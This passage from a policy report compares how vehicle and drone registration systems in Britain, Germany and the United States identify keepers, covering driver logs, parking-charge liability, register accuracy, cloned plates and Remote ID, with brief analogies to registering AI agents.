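If the authorities cannot identify the driver after a traffic offence, section 31a of the German vehicle licensing regulations (StVZO) allows them to order the Halter to keep a driver's log so that future drivers are easier to find. Before each journey, the Halter or someone acting for him must write down the driver's name and address, the registration number, and the date and time. Promptly after the journey, he must record when it ended and sign the entry. He must produce the log for inspection on request and keep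 it for six months after the order expires. An order can cover several vehicles, including ones the Halter registers later, so selling the car does not necessarily end the obligation.

German administrative courts have rejected keepers' objection that the order punishes them for using their right to silence. The courts treat the log as a precaution against future offences rather than a penalty for the last one, and they have held that nobody has a double right to stay silent and also be spared the log. They generally accept an order after a single offence if it was serious enough to carry a penalty point. The authorities must first make a reasonable effort to find the driver, which normally includes asking the Halter promptly, while he can still be expected to remember who was driving.

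The log does nothing about the offence that led to it, and a dishonest keeper can write down the wrong name. Its advantage is that it mainly burdens keepers whose vehicles have already been driven by someone who could not be traced. Section 172 puts similar pressure on every British company with vehicles, whether or not anything has gone wrong.

### Paying unless someone else is named

When a driver overstays in a British supermarket car park, the company that runs it has a civil claim against the driver for breaking the terms on the signs. Before October 2012, a company in England or Wales was unlikely to collect if it did not know who the driver was. Schedule 4 to the *Protection of Freedoms Act 2012* allowed it to recover the charge from the vehicle's keeper instead.

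The right covers private land but not public roads or council car parks. The company can use it only if it does not know the driver's name and address, asks DVLA for the keeper's details, and sends a notice within a set time. The notice invites the keeper either to pay or to name the driver. If neither happens within 28 days, the company can claim from the keeper up to the amount the notice stated as unpaid. The charity CPAG notes that companies sometimes add up to £70 for debt recovery, and that county courts have disagreed about whether they may. A keeper who proves that his car had been stolen owes nothing.

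Unlike Francis, a keeper who ignores such a notice commits no offence. He can avoid naming a friend who was driving by paying the charge himself. A keeper who would rather not pay has a reason to name the driver, and can do so even after the 28 days if the company has not yet started court proceedings. The rule suits small debts because the company can get its money without anyone forcing the keeper to answer. It would be a poor way to deal with dangerous driving, because a wealthy keeper could pay to keep the driver anonymous.

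Germany applies a milder version to illegal parking. If the authorities cannot identify the driver without disproportionate effort, the Halter pays the costs of the proceedings but not the fine.

### How a charge passes to the person who hired the car

The 2012 rules let a hire firm pass on the charge for a customer who overstays in a car park, if the firm has the right documents. A firm that had to pay every such charge itself would soon be in financial trouble. Suppose a customer overstays on 1 March and the parking company leaves no ticket on the windscreen.

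1. The car park company obtains the hire firm's name from DVLA. Its notice must reach the firm by 15 March, and arrives on 12 March.
2. The hire firm has until 9 April to supply a signed statement naming the customer, a copy of the hire agreement, and a copy of a statement in which the customer accepted responsibility for parking charges and gave an address. It supplies all three on 20 March, and the company can no longer claim from the firm.
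3. The company has until 10 April to send the customer a notice of its own, with copies of the firm's documents and the original notice. The customer receives it on 28 March.
4. If the customer has not paid by the end of 17 April, the company can claim the money from the customer.

A firm that cannot produce the customer's signed statement remains liable, even if everyone agrees who had the car. Hire firms therefore collect the signature before they hand over the keys. The procedure depends on a record that the firm made before anything went wrong, when the customer still wanted the car.

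The same rules cover leases, because they apply to hire periods of any length. They exclude hire purchase, in which the customer is buying the car in instalments. For the hatchback, the leasing company can pass a parking charge to the engineering firm as described above. The firm cannot then pass it on to the sales representative who parked the car, even if it can name him. It owes the money as hirer and has to try to recover it from him under its own staff rules.

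After a speeding notice, the police can trace the representative, because section 172 lets them question the engineering firm as well as the keeper. Parliament evidently cared more about finding the individual in cases of dangerous driving than in cases of unpaid parking charges.

### Paying for harm without being at fault

Naming the driver may not help an injured pedestrian much if the driver has no money. Germany's road traffic act (StVG), which dates from 1909, addresses this in section 7 by requiring the Halter, or keeper, to pay for deaths, injuries and property damage caused by the vehicle while in operation. The victim does not have to prove that the Halter or the driver did anything wrong, so the Halter must pay even if a well-maintained car hits a cyclist because a tyre bursts.

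The Halter originally escaped liability if the accident was unavoidable and did not result from a fault in the vehicle. Since 2002, only force majeure, an extraordinary outside event, has excused the Halter. The act caps this liability, currently at €5 million for deaths and injuries and €1 million for property in an ordinary accident. A victim who can prove negligence may claim more under the general law.

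If someone uses the car without the Halter's knowledge and consent, that person is liable instead of the Halter, unless the Halter carelessly made this possible, for example by leaving the keys in the ignition. A Halter who lends the car to a friend or gives it to an employee remains liable. This rule explains why the German definition of a Halter is based on benefit and control. The person who gains from putting a dangerous machine on the road, and who decides how people use it, also pays for the damage it does.

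New York adopted a narrower rule in 1924, now section 388 of its Vehicle and Traffic Law. An owner, even one who did nothing wrong, is liable for injuries caused by the negligence of anyone driving the vehicle with the owner's permission. The owner would not be liable for injuries caused by a burst tyre on a carefully driven and maintained car, because the driver was not negligent. Courts presume that the driver had permission unless the owner produces substantial evidence otherwise. The rule gives owners a reason to lend their cars carefully, and it often gives victims a better-insured person to sue.

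British law took neither course. A keeper does not have to pay for an injury merely because he is the keeper. Parliament instead made insurance for injuries to other people compulsory from the 1930s, and a body funded by motor insurers compensates people injured by uninsured or untraced drivers. A pedestrian may therefore receive compensation even when the register does not help trace the driver, so there is less need to make the keeper pay.

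### The Graves Amendment

Rules like New York's were expensive for firms that owned thousands of cars and rented or leased them to others. A rental company could face a claim for millions of dollars because a customer had run a red light. In 2003 the finance arms of several car makers stopped leasing cars in New York, and in 2005 Congress passed the Graves Amendment.

Under the amendment, no state may hold a firm in the business of renting or leasing vehicles liable for a customer's accident simply "by reason of being the owner". The protection applies only if the firm itself was not negligent and committed no crime. A victim can still sue a company that rented out a car with worn brakes or gave the keys to someone who was obviously drunk. States may still require rental companies to carry a minimum amount of insurance. The protection does not cover private owners, so a New Yorker who lends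 a car to a cousin is still liable under section 388.

Supporters argued that a rental company cannot supervise a customer on the road and should not pay for an accident it could not have prevented. They also said that large awards in a few states raised prices for customers elsewhere. Critics replied that injured people would go uncompensated. If a customer with $25,000 of insurance causes injuries that cost $400,000 to treat, the victim could once have claimed the difference from the rental company but must now usually try to recover it from the customer, who may be unable to pay.

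Florida's legislature had already limited what a short-term rental company owed for a customer's negligence, in an attempt to protect both sides. The basic limits were $100,000 for each injured person and $300,000 for each accident, with up to $500,000 more for economic losses if the customer had too little insurance. In 2011 the state's supreme court held that the Graves Amendment had overridden the state law, so rental companies no longer owed even the limited amount.

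The critics have the better argument about who can bear the loss. A rental company can insure its whole fleet and add the cost to each day's hire, while a pedestrian cannot plan for being hit by a customer who is unable to pay. The supporters are right that unlimited liability could drive firms out of a state, but Florida's limits on liability had already removed much of that risk.

The British parking rules release a hire firm only after it has supplied the customer's name, address and signed acceptance of responsibility, so the claimant always has somebody else to pursue. The Graves Amendment protects rental companies without this condition, even if the victim cannot find the customer or the customer cannot pay. Lawmakers considering similar protection for other businesses that rent out equipment, including cloud companies, could require the business to identify its customer first.

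## 1998 to 2026: recording sales and keeping the vehicle record true

A letter has to reach the current keeper before they can name a driver or pay a parking charge. If the car has been sold and nobody has told DVLA, the letter goes to the previous keeper. The Department for Transport's *Vehicle excise duty evasion statistics* (2023) reports that 20% of the licensed vehicles that cameras recorded on UK roads in June and early July 2023 had changed hands since the previous October. At that rate, a register that nobody updated would be badly out of date within a few years.

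### A private sale

Suppose a teacher in Leeds sells her car to a plumber in York. Under the government's guidance, *Selling a vehicle*, she gives him the green "new keeper" slip from the log book and tells DVLA his full name and address, which she can do online with the log book's 11-digit reference number. She then destroys the rest of the log book, and DVLA writes to confirm that she is no longer the keeper, according to *Sold your vehicle to a private individual or business*. The plumber receives a new log book by post.

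The plumber has less to do. He must tax the car before he drives it, or declare it off the road, because the seller's tax does not pass to him (*Tell DVLA you've sold, transferred or bought a vehicle*). The online procedure does not ask him to confirm the name and address that the teacher typed, so if she mistypes the house number, or he gives her a false name, the error goes into the register. An honest buyer has a reason to give the right details, since his log book comes to that address and he will want it when he sells the car.

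In practice the plumber becomes the keeper when he takes the car away, but the register does not change until someone tells DVLA. *The Road Vehicles (Registration and Licensing) Regulations 2002* require the registered keeper, here the teacher, to report the change. If a speed camera photographs the car that evening, the police may write to her, and she will have to name him.

If she forgets to report the sale, her duty continues until she does. *Failing to notify DVLA of change of keeper/ownership*, a guide by the law firm Stephensons, gives the maximum fine as £1,000 and describes this as the most common registration and licensing offence that DVLA prosecutes. She also loses money by waiting, because DVLA refunds her tax only for the full months left after it receives her report. Meanwhile, the plumber's parking charges arrive at her house. He could correct the record by applying for a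 log book himself, but a buyer who wants to avoid those letters has a reason not to. The law sensibly gives the duty to the seller, because she suffers most from an outdated entry.

### Dealers, exports and scrapyards

When the buyer is a dealer, the seller hands over the log book and tells DVLA, as *Sold your vehicle into the motor trade* explains. The dealer can report the sale instead if the seller agrees, but DVLA (2021) warns that legal responsibility stays with the seller. DVLA then removes the seller from its records, according to *Bought a vehicle into the trade*, and the car has no registered keeper until the dealer sells it and reports the sale.

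| Event | Who tells DVLA | Effect on the entry |
|---|---|---|
| Sale to a private buyer | Seller | Buyer becomes registered keeper |
| Sale to a dealer | Seller, or dealer with the seller's consent | Seller's name comes off; no keeper replaces it |
| Sale by a dealer | Dealer | Buyer becomes registered keeper |
| Permanent export | Seller, by post, with the buyer's name and address | Car leaves the British record |
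| Scrapping | Keeper; an authorised scrapyard also issues a certificate | Record shows the car as destroyed |

Some cars never reappear after entering the trade. Autocar's *Number plate "wild west" in UK as 750k cars 'disappear' every year* quotes Andy Latham, who chairs the Vehicle Recyclers Association, as saying that between 650,000 and 841,000 vehicles a year are "potentially unaccounted for". Latham obtained the figures from DVLA through a freedom of information request. He accepts that some of these vehicles are legally off the road, so the figures do not show how many thieves have stripped or shipped abroad. His association also has an interest in action against unlicensed dismantlers, who compete with legitimate recyclers.

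Latham suggests that the register should name the trader without adding to the number of previous keepers in the log book. This would probably answer the trade's main objection, since a long list of keepers tends to put buyers off. It would also give the police a firm to contact while the car sits on a forecourt.

### Declaring a car off the road

Before 1998, a keeper who let a car's tax lapse did not have to explain why, so DVLA could not tell from its records whether the car was off the road or being driven untaxed. Since January 1998, keepers have had to either renew the tax or make a Statutory Off Road Notification (SORN), which declares that the vehicle is off the public road. A keeper who does neither breaks the rules, whatever has happened to the car.

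Until January 2004, the authorities normally had to catch an untaxed car on the road to penalise anyone for using it. Under continuous registration, introduced that month, the registered keeper of an untaxed vehicle commits an offence unless he has declared it off the road, told DVLA that he no longer has it, or can rely on another exception such as theft. DVLA compares its tax records with the register and can send the keeper an £80 penalty, halved for prompt payment, without anyone having seen the car.

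The rule matters most to people who have sold a car without telling DVLA. If the tax runs out and the buyer does not renew it, the seller gets the penalty, which gives sellers a strong reason to report the sale. Until they do, the register can still be used to find someone who can say where the car went. The rule can be hard on a seller whose notification was lost in the post, so the confirmation letter is worth keeping.

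Continuous registration did not quickly end evasion. DVLA's targets included making the vehicle database 97.5% accurate by July 2005 and cutting evasion to 2.5% by December 2007, according to the National Audit Office (2006), which audits government spending. Evasion rose from 3.4% in 2004 to 3.6% in 2005, costing £147 million. The National Audit Office's *Vehicle Excise Duty account 2005-06* notes that DVLA had been unable to run its usual advertising before the 2005 survey. If advertising makes that much difference, some evaders simply forget to pay.

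Tax gives the government a large financial interest in an accurate register. In 2025–26 DVLA collected £9.0 billion in vehicle tax and £113 million in fines and penalties, according to the National Audit Office.

### When the plates stay with the seller

A New York seller takes the plates off before handing over the car. He can move them to another vehicle, with the state's approval, or return them to the Department of Motor Vehicles. The buyer takes the signed certificate of title and registers the car under a different plate number. If the seller cancels his insurance without returning the plates, the state can suspend his registration and, after a longer period without insurance, his driving licence.

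In New York, a buyer who fails to register has a car without plates, which any police officer can see, whereas in Britain the car still has a valid number that leads to the seller. But a New York number can appear on two different cars in the same year, so an investigator needs the date of an incident as well as the number.

Under New York's method, the buyer also needs a legal way to drive home. American states issue temporary permits or tags for this, and these have created opportunities for fraud.

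### What roadside cameras found

The best long-running evidence on how well Britain's system works comes from a survey of unlicensed vehicles, meaning those without current tax. Each survey covers more than a million vehicles. In June and early July 2023, the Department for Transport used cameras at 269 sites across the UK to read the number plates of passing vehicles, and researchers compared them with DVLA's records to estimate how many vehicles were unlicensed.

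| Survey year | Unlicensed vehicles in UK traffic | Note |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 0.6% | Last survey before the 2014 changes |
| 2015 | 1.4% | |
| 2017 | 1.8% | |
| 2019 | 1.6% | |
| 2021 | 1.9% | Excludes motorcycles |
| 2023 | 1.3% | New method; not comparable with earlier years |

On 1 October 2014, the government abolished the paper tax disc displayed in the windscreen, so drivers lost a daily reminder of when their tax ran out. From the same date, tax no longer passed to the buyer with the car. Until then, someone who bought a car with five months' tax left could drive it for five months before having to tax it. The Department for Transport's *Vehicle excise duty evasion statistics* for 2015 attribute the increase in evasion since 2013 "probably largely" to these changes. By 2017 the evasion rate was three times the 2013 figure, and the department then also cited changes to vehicle licensing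 in April 2017. The rate fell to 1.6% in 2019, a decrease the department reported as statistically significant.

Both changes happened on the same day, so the totals do not show the effect of each. The department's figures on recent sales suggest that the rule on buyers matters. In 2023, 35% of unlicensed vehicles had changed hands since the previous October, compared with 20% of licensed ones. Given the overall unlicensed rate of 1.3%, a vehicle with a recent change of keeper was about twice as likely to be unlicensed as other vehicles. Vehicles that DVLA listed as between keepers made up 22% of unlicensed vehicles that year but only 1% of licensed ones.

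About 54% of the unlicensed vehicles had been untaxed for less than two months before June, so many drivers had probably missed a deadline or not yet done the paperwork after a purchase. Another 11% had been untaxed for more than a year.

The new rule may have made the list of keepers more accurate even while it increased tax evasion. Sellers used to include the remaining tax in the price of the car, but now they have to report the sale to get that money back. DVLA's accuracy figures cannot be used to confirm this, because DVLA also changed how it measures accuracy in 2014.

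The apparent drop in 2023 is not evidence of better compliance, because DVLA had improved its data on private plates that keepers moved between vehicles online. In earlier surveys, researchers could not check the tax status of these vehicles and assumed that all of them were evading tax. The Department for Transport planned another survey for summer 2025 but has postponed the next release, according to its *Vehicles statistics*, so the 2023 figures remain the latest.

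### Whether the name is right

The roadside survey cannot measure how often a registration number leads to the right person, because an untaxed car may still be traceable to a keeper who has perhaps only forgotten to renew, and a taxed car may have the wrong keeper on record. The official figures on that question need to be read with some care.

In October 2025 DVLA's database held 52,898,866 vehicles, of which 49,270,958, or 93%, were "contactable and traceable". In *Motor Vehicles*, the transport minister Simon Lightwood (2025) told Parliament that about 2,889,000 of the others were in the motor trade, where a vehicle may legitimately have no registered keeper. The remaining vehicles, roughly 739,000 or 1.4% of the total, were neither in the trade nor counted as traceable. DVLA counted about 98.5% of vehicles outside the trade as traceable.

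These figures are based on the information DVLA already holds, so they do not measure how many letters would reach the person who has the car. If the teacher never reported her sale, she would still be easy to contact at her Leeds address, and her old car could count as traceable. Lightwood said DVLA had no figure for how many people failed to report a change of keeper.

Earlier surveys tried to check the entries against real people. Jamieson (2002) told Parliament that 92% of DVLA's mail reached the correct keeper in January 2001. In 2014 DVLA wrote to 3,592 registered keepers and asked them to confirm that they still had the vehicle and that their details were correct. For those who did not reply, it compared its records with those of Experian, a credit reference company.

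DVLA (2014) estimated that 93.5% of keepers were immediately traceable, another 3% could eventually be traced, and 3.5% could not be traced. The result was slightly above the agency's 95% target if the eventually traceable keepers are counted, and slightly below it if they are not. The traceable share was 99.8% among people who replied to the letters, but would fall to 84% overall if everyone who did not reply was untraceable. The agency warned that the comparison with Experian measured how closely two databases agreed, which is not quite the same as finding a keeper.

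DVLA told the British Parking Association, in response to a freedom of information request, that 18,260 vehicles were recorded with the agency's own Swansea office in place of a named keeper, according to Autocar. Sarah Coombes, a Labour MP, suspects the true number of cars without keepers is far higher than the official one. During a police patrol in West Bromwich, she heard the number plate system sound an alert every 30 seconds, and an officer told her these were cars with no registered keeper. The 2023 roadside survey is better evidence than one patrol, and its figures imply that about one vehicle in a hundred on the road was between keepers.

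It is unclear how many offences go unpunished as a result. In June 2026, someone asked Greater Manchester Police how often it had dropped driving cases in 2025 because it had no keeper's details. The force replied that it did not record these cases separately and would have to review individual files to count them (*Vehicle no registered keeper incidents for year 2025*, 2026).

### Cloned and unreadable plates

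Louise Fletcher, a nurse from Worthing, bought a Nissan Juke from a dealer and soon began to receive penalties from London, nearly 100 miles away. One was for allegedly driving the wrong way down a one-way street, and she also faced a claim over an alleged hit and run. According to Autocar, someone is suspected of copying her registration number from photographs in the dealer's online advertisement.

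The number in Fletcher's case led to a real car and its correct keeper. A more accurate list of keepers would not have helped her, because the car carrying the plate was not the one registered under that number. Police could detect a copied plate by stopping the car and checking its VIN, but a roadside camera cannot read the VIN. The roadside tax survey misses clones for the same reason, so a stolen car carrying a taxed car's number looks taxed.

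Reports of suspected cloning rose from 7,430 in 2021 to 11,395 in 2025, according to BVRLA's *Crackdown on illegal number plates* (2026). The 2025 figure is about one report for every 4,600 vehicles on DVLA's database. The true amount of cloning could be higher or lower, because some reports will be mistaken and keepers have no reason to report a copied number until it attracts a penalty.

Other drivers stop cameras from reading a genuine number. The Department for Transport's *Crackdown on illegal number plates with new government funded roads policing team* describes "ghost plates" covered with a transparent film that cameras cannot read through. Police cameras read about 100 million plates a day, and 1% to 2% of the readings are unreadable or incomplete, according to Matt Willmot, who leads a national operation on number plates. He attributes only some of these to deliberate concealment.

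Parliament's all-party group on transport safety reported in December 2025 that one vehicle in 15 had an illegal plate, according to IoTA's *MPs warn one-in-15 vehicles have illegal number plates* (2025). Illegal plates are a much broader category than cloned plates. The RAC, the Motor Insurers' Bureau and a trade body for plate manufacturers paid for the inquiry, according to the plate dealer Regtransfers. Insurers have reasons to want better enforcement, and established manufacturers could gain from tighter control of their competitors.

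Coombes thinks too many businesses can make plates. Britain has more than 34,000 suppliers, in a system designed for a few thousand. According to the RAC's *Parliamentary group uncovers widespread number plate illegality, putting national security at risk* (2025), the parliamentary group wants annual fees and regular audits for suppliers, as well as security features on the plates. These measures are less drastic than Chicago's takeover of plate production in 1904.

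The government has begun to act on false and unreadable plates. In January 2026 it consulted on penalty points and vehicle seizure for people in charge of a vehicle with a false plate, according to Parallel Parliament's *Vehicle Number Plates*. A proposed technical standard would require flat plates and make ghost plates harder to obtain, according to an answer published by UK Parliament. In September 2026 the Department for Transport announced funding for a national roads policing centre, which will test goggles that let officers spot plates that cameras cannot read. The goggles may help officers detect films and coatings, but a well-made cloned plate looks like any other plate.

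### Temporary tags, companies and nominees

In Texas, licensed dealers could print temporary paper tags for buyers through a state website. Fraudsters set up sham dealerships to gain access, then sold tags to people who had bought no car from them. Federal prosecutors accused three people of selling more than half a million tags. Such a tag could appear in the state's database under the name of an invented buyer. In July 2025 Texas began replacing the paper tags with metal plates, which are harder to fake, but the state still has to check who gets dealer access.

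Another method uses a genuine company. Montana has no general sales tax, so someone in a high-tax state may set up a Montana company to own an expensive car and register it there. That person then drives the car at home, which may break the home state's tax and registration laws. The registration number leads to the company and often to the address of an agent who forms such companies for a fee. Investigators can usually find the person behind the company, but they need its records as well as the vehicle register.

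Using a nominee keeper takes even less preparation. Someone who expects fines registers the car in the name of a relative, or of a stranger who agrees for a small payment. The address may be correct and the nominee may answer letters, so an official check of the contact details would find nothing wrong. In Britain, a nominee who will not identify the driver risks a conviction, which makes the arrangement less appealing but is a weak deterrent for someone with no money and no driving licence to lose.

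### Does being identifiable change how people drive?

Edwardian supporters of number plates hoped drivers would behave better once witnesses could identify them. Direct evidence of this effect is hard to find, partly because countries introduced plates along with speed limits, licences and other rules. The closest modern study is about drivers' licences.

From January 2015, a California law, AB 60, let people who could not prove that they were in the United States legally get a driving licence. The state issued more than 600,000 such licences in the first year. *Providing driver's licenses to unauthorized immigrants in California improves traffic safety* (Lueders, Hainmueller and Lawrence, PNAS, 2017) compared changes in accidents in counties where the new licences were more common with changes in counties where they were less common.

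They found no discernible effect on the total number of accidents or the rate of fatal ones, but hit-and-runs fell by an estimated 7% to 10%, or about 4,000 in 2015. Most of the new licence holders had probably been driving already, which would explain why accidents did not increase. The drop in hit-and-runs suggests that some of these drivers became more willing to stay after a crash.

The study attributes the improvement to licences reducing drivers' fear of deportation and of losing their cars. Before 2015, an unlicensed driver who waited for the police after a minor collision could face either. If this is right, the improvement came from making it safer to be identified, and a plate on the car would not have had the same effect. The study covers only the first year in one state, and it compares counties, so it cannot show what individual licence holders did after a crash.

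These licences identify drivers rather than keepers, so the study cannot show that vehicle registers prevent hit-and-runs, much less that agent IDs would make people use AI agents more carefully. But it gives a reason to consider what else registration exposes people to, because some will stay off the register or run away if it brings penalties unrelated to the harm it is meant to address.

### Who can look up a keeper

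Parking companies are now among the largest users of Britain's register. They asked DVLA for keepers' details 14,371,841 times in the year to March 2025, more than twice as often as six years earlier, according to the RAC's *Private parking companies issue a record 14.4m tickets to drivers*. In 2001–02, DVLA made fewer than a million disclosures in total to people and organisations with "reasonable cause". Parking companies issued 13.1 million tickets between April and December 2025, 19% more than in the same months of 2024, according to STV News' *Drivers handed 48,000 parking tickets every day by private firms*.

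Lightwood (2026) confirmed in *Parking* in March that the fee is still £2.50 per request. At that price, the companies' requests in 2024–25 would have cost them about £36 million. The fee discourages requests made out of curiosity, but it does little to discourage weak claims because it is small compared with a £100 parking charge. A company can obtain the keeper's address before a court has considered whether the driver owes anything.

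DVLA relies partly on audits to check that companies use the data properly. According to an RAC headline, a government audit found issues with how over half of the parking firms used the data, although "issues" may cover poor paperwork as well as serious misuse. Outsiders have sometimes struggled to examine these audits. In a 2018 case, the ICO, the data protection regulator, considered a complaint from a man whose request for audit information DVLA had refused. He cited five earlier requests in which DVLA had provided such information.

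The United States restricted access to motor vehicle records after a stalker killed the actress Rebecca Schaeffer at her Los Angeles home in 1989. He had obtained her address through a private investigator, who got it from California's records. In 1994 Congress passed the Driver's Privacy Protection Act, which generally bars states from disclosing personal details in motor vehicle records except for permitted purposes, such as police work, court cases and insurance claims.

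## 2015 to 2026: registering drones and their operators

Several places tried to register bicycles and gave up. The United States and Britain register drones or their operators, even though drones are also cheap and numerous, and the pilot of a dangerously flown drone may be out of sight a few streets away. People replace drones often and control them remotely, so drones resemble AI agents in some ways that cars do not.

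### A rule, a court case and an act of Congress

In December 2015 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American airspace, told owners of drones weighing between 0.55 and 55 pounds (about 250 grams to 25 kilograms) to register for $5. About 760,000 hobbyists had registered by the time a court ruled on the requirement in 2017, according to *That Won't Fly*, an account by the law firm Kelley Drye.

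John Taylor, who flew model aircraft in Washington, D.C., wanted to keep flying without registering, according to the legal website Lawfare. He asked the federal appeals court there to overturn the registration rule for model aircraft. A 2012 law barred the FAA from issuing "any rule or regulation regarding a model aircraft", and drones flown for fun counted as model aircraft. Taylor won in May 2017, according to Justia's *Taylor v. Huerta* (2017). The court left it to Congress to decide whether the law needed changing, writing that "we must follow the statute as written", as quoted in the Center for Agricultural Law and Taxation's *Federal Court of Appeals Vacates Registration Requirement for Model Aircraft*.

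Taylor won because the FAA lacked the power to make the rule, and the case did not settle whether registering hobbyists was a good idea. Congress restored the rule that December, in a provision reproduced by Rupprecht Law, an aviation law practice. Soon afterwards, FAA registrations reached one million, 878,000 of them by hobbyists, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. In 2018 Congress removed most of the exemption for hobbyists, which allowed the FAA to require their drones to transmit identification in flight as well.

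### One number per person or one per drone

Americans who fly drones only for fun register once and put the same number on every drone they own. Commercial operators register each drone separately.

Registering the person suits machines that owners often crash and replace, because owners don't have to apply for a new number after each purchase. But officials cannot tell how many drones there are. FAA's *Drones by the Numbers* (2025) lists 837,513 "drones registered" in November 2025. This total combines 453,635 commercial registrations, one per drone; 371,334 recreational registrations, one per person; and 12,544 paper registrations, typically for heavier drones.

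An FAA forecast put the recreational fleet at about 1.85 million drones in 2025, or about five for each registered flyer. The forecast appears in ASSURE's *Small Unmanned Aircraft System (sUAS) Traffic Analysis* (2025), a study by a university group that does research for the FAA. Some hobbyists own several drones, but the trade website DroneXL (2026) argues that many others do not know they must register or do not bother.

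Registering each drone gives a better count, but owners rarely have a reason to report that they have lost one or thrown it away. American registrations expire after three years, which removes these drones from the list. By 2025 operators had registered 1.07 million commercial drones, but the register held only 424,000, according to FAA figures quoted by Unmanned Airspace. Expiry is simpler than chasing owners for reports, but it can also remove a drone that is still flying.

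Britain registers the operator whether the drone is used for work or fun. Since November 2019, the person or organisation responsible for a drone has had to get an operator ID from the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) and label each drone with it. The person flying it needs a separate flyer ID, which requires passing an online test. A parent may therefore hold the operator ID for a drone that a child flies.

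The CAA changed the weight thresholds at the start of 2026.

| Weight of drone | Before 2026 | Since 1 January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Under 100 g | Operator ID if it has a camera and is not a toy | No ID required |
| 100 g to under 250 g | Operator ID if it has a camera and is not a toy | Flyer ID; operator ID too if it has a camera |
| 250 g or more | Both | Both |

The change matters most for small camera drones such as the DJI Mini 4 Pro, which weighs 249 grams and was the most common model in the ASSURE study. Its British owners already needed an operator ID, and its pilots must now also take the test. In the United States, a drone of 0.55 pounds or less needs no registration if its owner flies it only for fun, and manufacturers have designed several popular models to weigh just under that limit.

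A registry of AI agents could likewise give a travel agency one number or give a separate number to each AI agent or instance that the agency runs. Estonia's approach to agents also relies on one code per person.

### From a label to a radio signal

A bystander can't read a label on a drone 300 feet up the way they can read a car's number plate. In 2016, Congress told the FAA to develop a way to identify drones and their operators remotely (Judge Pillard, *Brennan v. Dickson*, 2022). The FAA issued the Remote ID rule in January 2021 and calls the technology a "digital license plate".

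1. From take-off to shutdown, the drone broadcasts a message at least once a second by Wi-Fi or Bluetooth. The message contains the drone's serial number, position, altitude and speed, the position of the pilot's controls, the time, and any emergency.
2. Anyone within range can read the message with a suitable phone app. It does not contain a name or address.
3. A police officer who wants the owner's name sends the serial number to an FAA agent.
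4. The agent looks up the number in the FAA's register and gives the officer the owner's details. The owner may not have been the pilot.

Owners of older drones can attach a broadcast module, which transmits the take-off point instead of the pilot's current position. They can also fly without Remote ID at sites the FAA has approved for the purpose.

The drone's signal gives the position of the controls, which a car's number plate does not. An officer who receives the signal during a flight can walk over to the pilot and ask for a name without using the register. But the officer has to be quick, because 38% of flights in the ASSURE study lasted less than five minutes and nearly 90% lasted less than 35.

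Remote ID has made registration more complicated for American hobbyists. They still have one registration number, but the drone broadcasts a serial number instead, so they must list the serial number of each drone or module in their registration. If a hobbyist sells a drone and leaves its serial number on the list, the broadcast leads to the seller, just as an outdated car registration leads to the previous keeper. A hobbyist can also move one module between several drones. ASSURE points out that the signal then identifies the operator but not which drone is in the air.

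Britain began requiring Remote ID for most new class-marked drones in January 2026 and will extend the requirement to many older ones in 2028. The British signal includes the operator's number as well as the drone's serial number, so officials can find the operator without a list of drones. The operator has to enter that number in the drone's settings, and a second-hand drone may keep transmitting the seller's number until the buyer changes it. Both countries therefore depend on someone updating a record after a sale, though in Britain the record is stored in the drone.

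The American rule does not require a way to check that a message is genuine, according to *TBRD* (2025), which proposes one. Someone could therefore transmit another drone's serial number, much as criminals clone number plates, and police could not stop the drone in the air to inspect it.

### How many drones comply

In April 2025, 50% of commercial registrations and 31% of recreational ones listed Remote ID equipment, according to FAA figures given to ASSURE. Owners entered this information themselves, and nobody checked the drones. Some owners may have compliant drones they have not listed, while a recreational registration that lists the equipment can cover several drones, and perhaps only one has it. The figures still suggest slow progress a year after the FAA's six-month grace period on enforcement ended in March 2024. The FAA had granted the extra time partly because too few broadcast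 modules were available.

Rupprecht Law found a worse result among about 7,500 registered aircraft from DJI and three smaller manufacturers, of which 4,612 (62%) appeared not to comply. These aircraft are a small part of the national fleet, and the three smaller firms are known for crop-spraying drones. The result is therefore a reason to look closely at agricultural operators, but it is weak evidence about hobbyists. The firm's Jonathan Rupprecht represented the drone shop owner who challenged Remote ID in court.

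Sensors provide better evidence of what drones do in the air. From November 2023 to November 2024, the ASSURE researchers ran seven Remote ID receivers at five places in Indiana and Florida and recorded about 6,300 flights. Two thirds of the messages came from drones within a mile of a receiver. The receivers cannot detect drones that do not broadcast, so the study could not estimate how many pilots ignore the rule.

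One of the recorded flights ended in February 2024, when a DJI Mini 3 hit the 811-foot Salesforce Tower in Indianapolis at a height of about 658 feet. It fell to the ground in eight seconds, reaching about 66 miles an hour. Nearby receivers let the researchers reconstruct its path and identify the model. But the Mini 3 weighs about 249 grams, so if the owner flew it only for fun, the register may have had no entry for its serial number. Remote ID can therefore record an accident in detail without identifying anyone responsible.

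A follow-up study used 166 sensors at 64 locations. The FAA publishes maps of the areas around airports showing the maximum height at which it can approve flights without further safety analysis. DroneXL reports that 58% of flights in the mapped areas exceeded those heights, in data collected up to November 2025. The researchers' own summary, ASSURE's *Analyze Drone Traffic*, calls this "a significant share". Some pilots may have had special permission, which the sensors cannot detect. Even so, every drone in the sample was broadcasting its serial number, so being identifiable did not by itself keep pilots within the limits. Many probably did not know the limits or did not expect anyone to be listening.

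### What police can do with the signal

The pilots had some reason to expect that nobody was monitoring their Remote ID signals. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, interviewed 23 law enforcement and drone industry groups for its report *Drones* (2024). The state, local and tribal police forces it contacted knew little about Remote ID. The FAA had 25 agents nationwide to answer requests for owners' names, and they usually replied within 48 hours. All seven law enforcement agencies that discussed this arrangement said the delay would slow their response. GAO did not choose a representative sample, but 25 agents could hardly have answered thousands of police forces quickly.

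A reply after two days is useful for investigating a crash, but too slow for an officer who sees a drone over a stadium and needs to know whether its owner is a local photographer or someone who isn't in the register.

Access to drone registration data has improved. By January 2026 the FAA had built a system that lets authorised users look up registrations directly, according to GAO's updates on its recommendations. Agencies within the Department of Homeland Security can use it, but the Department of Justice chose not to take part. In March 2026 the FAA showed local and state police an application for viewing registration data for drones flying nearby. GAO still listed its recommendation on Homeland Security's own app as open, although the department had expected to finish the work by August 2025.

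It is harder to say how often any of this leads to a penalty. GAO had recommended in an earlier report that the FAA obtain the data it needed to evaluate its enforcement against small drones.

### The privacy objection

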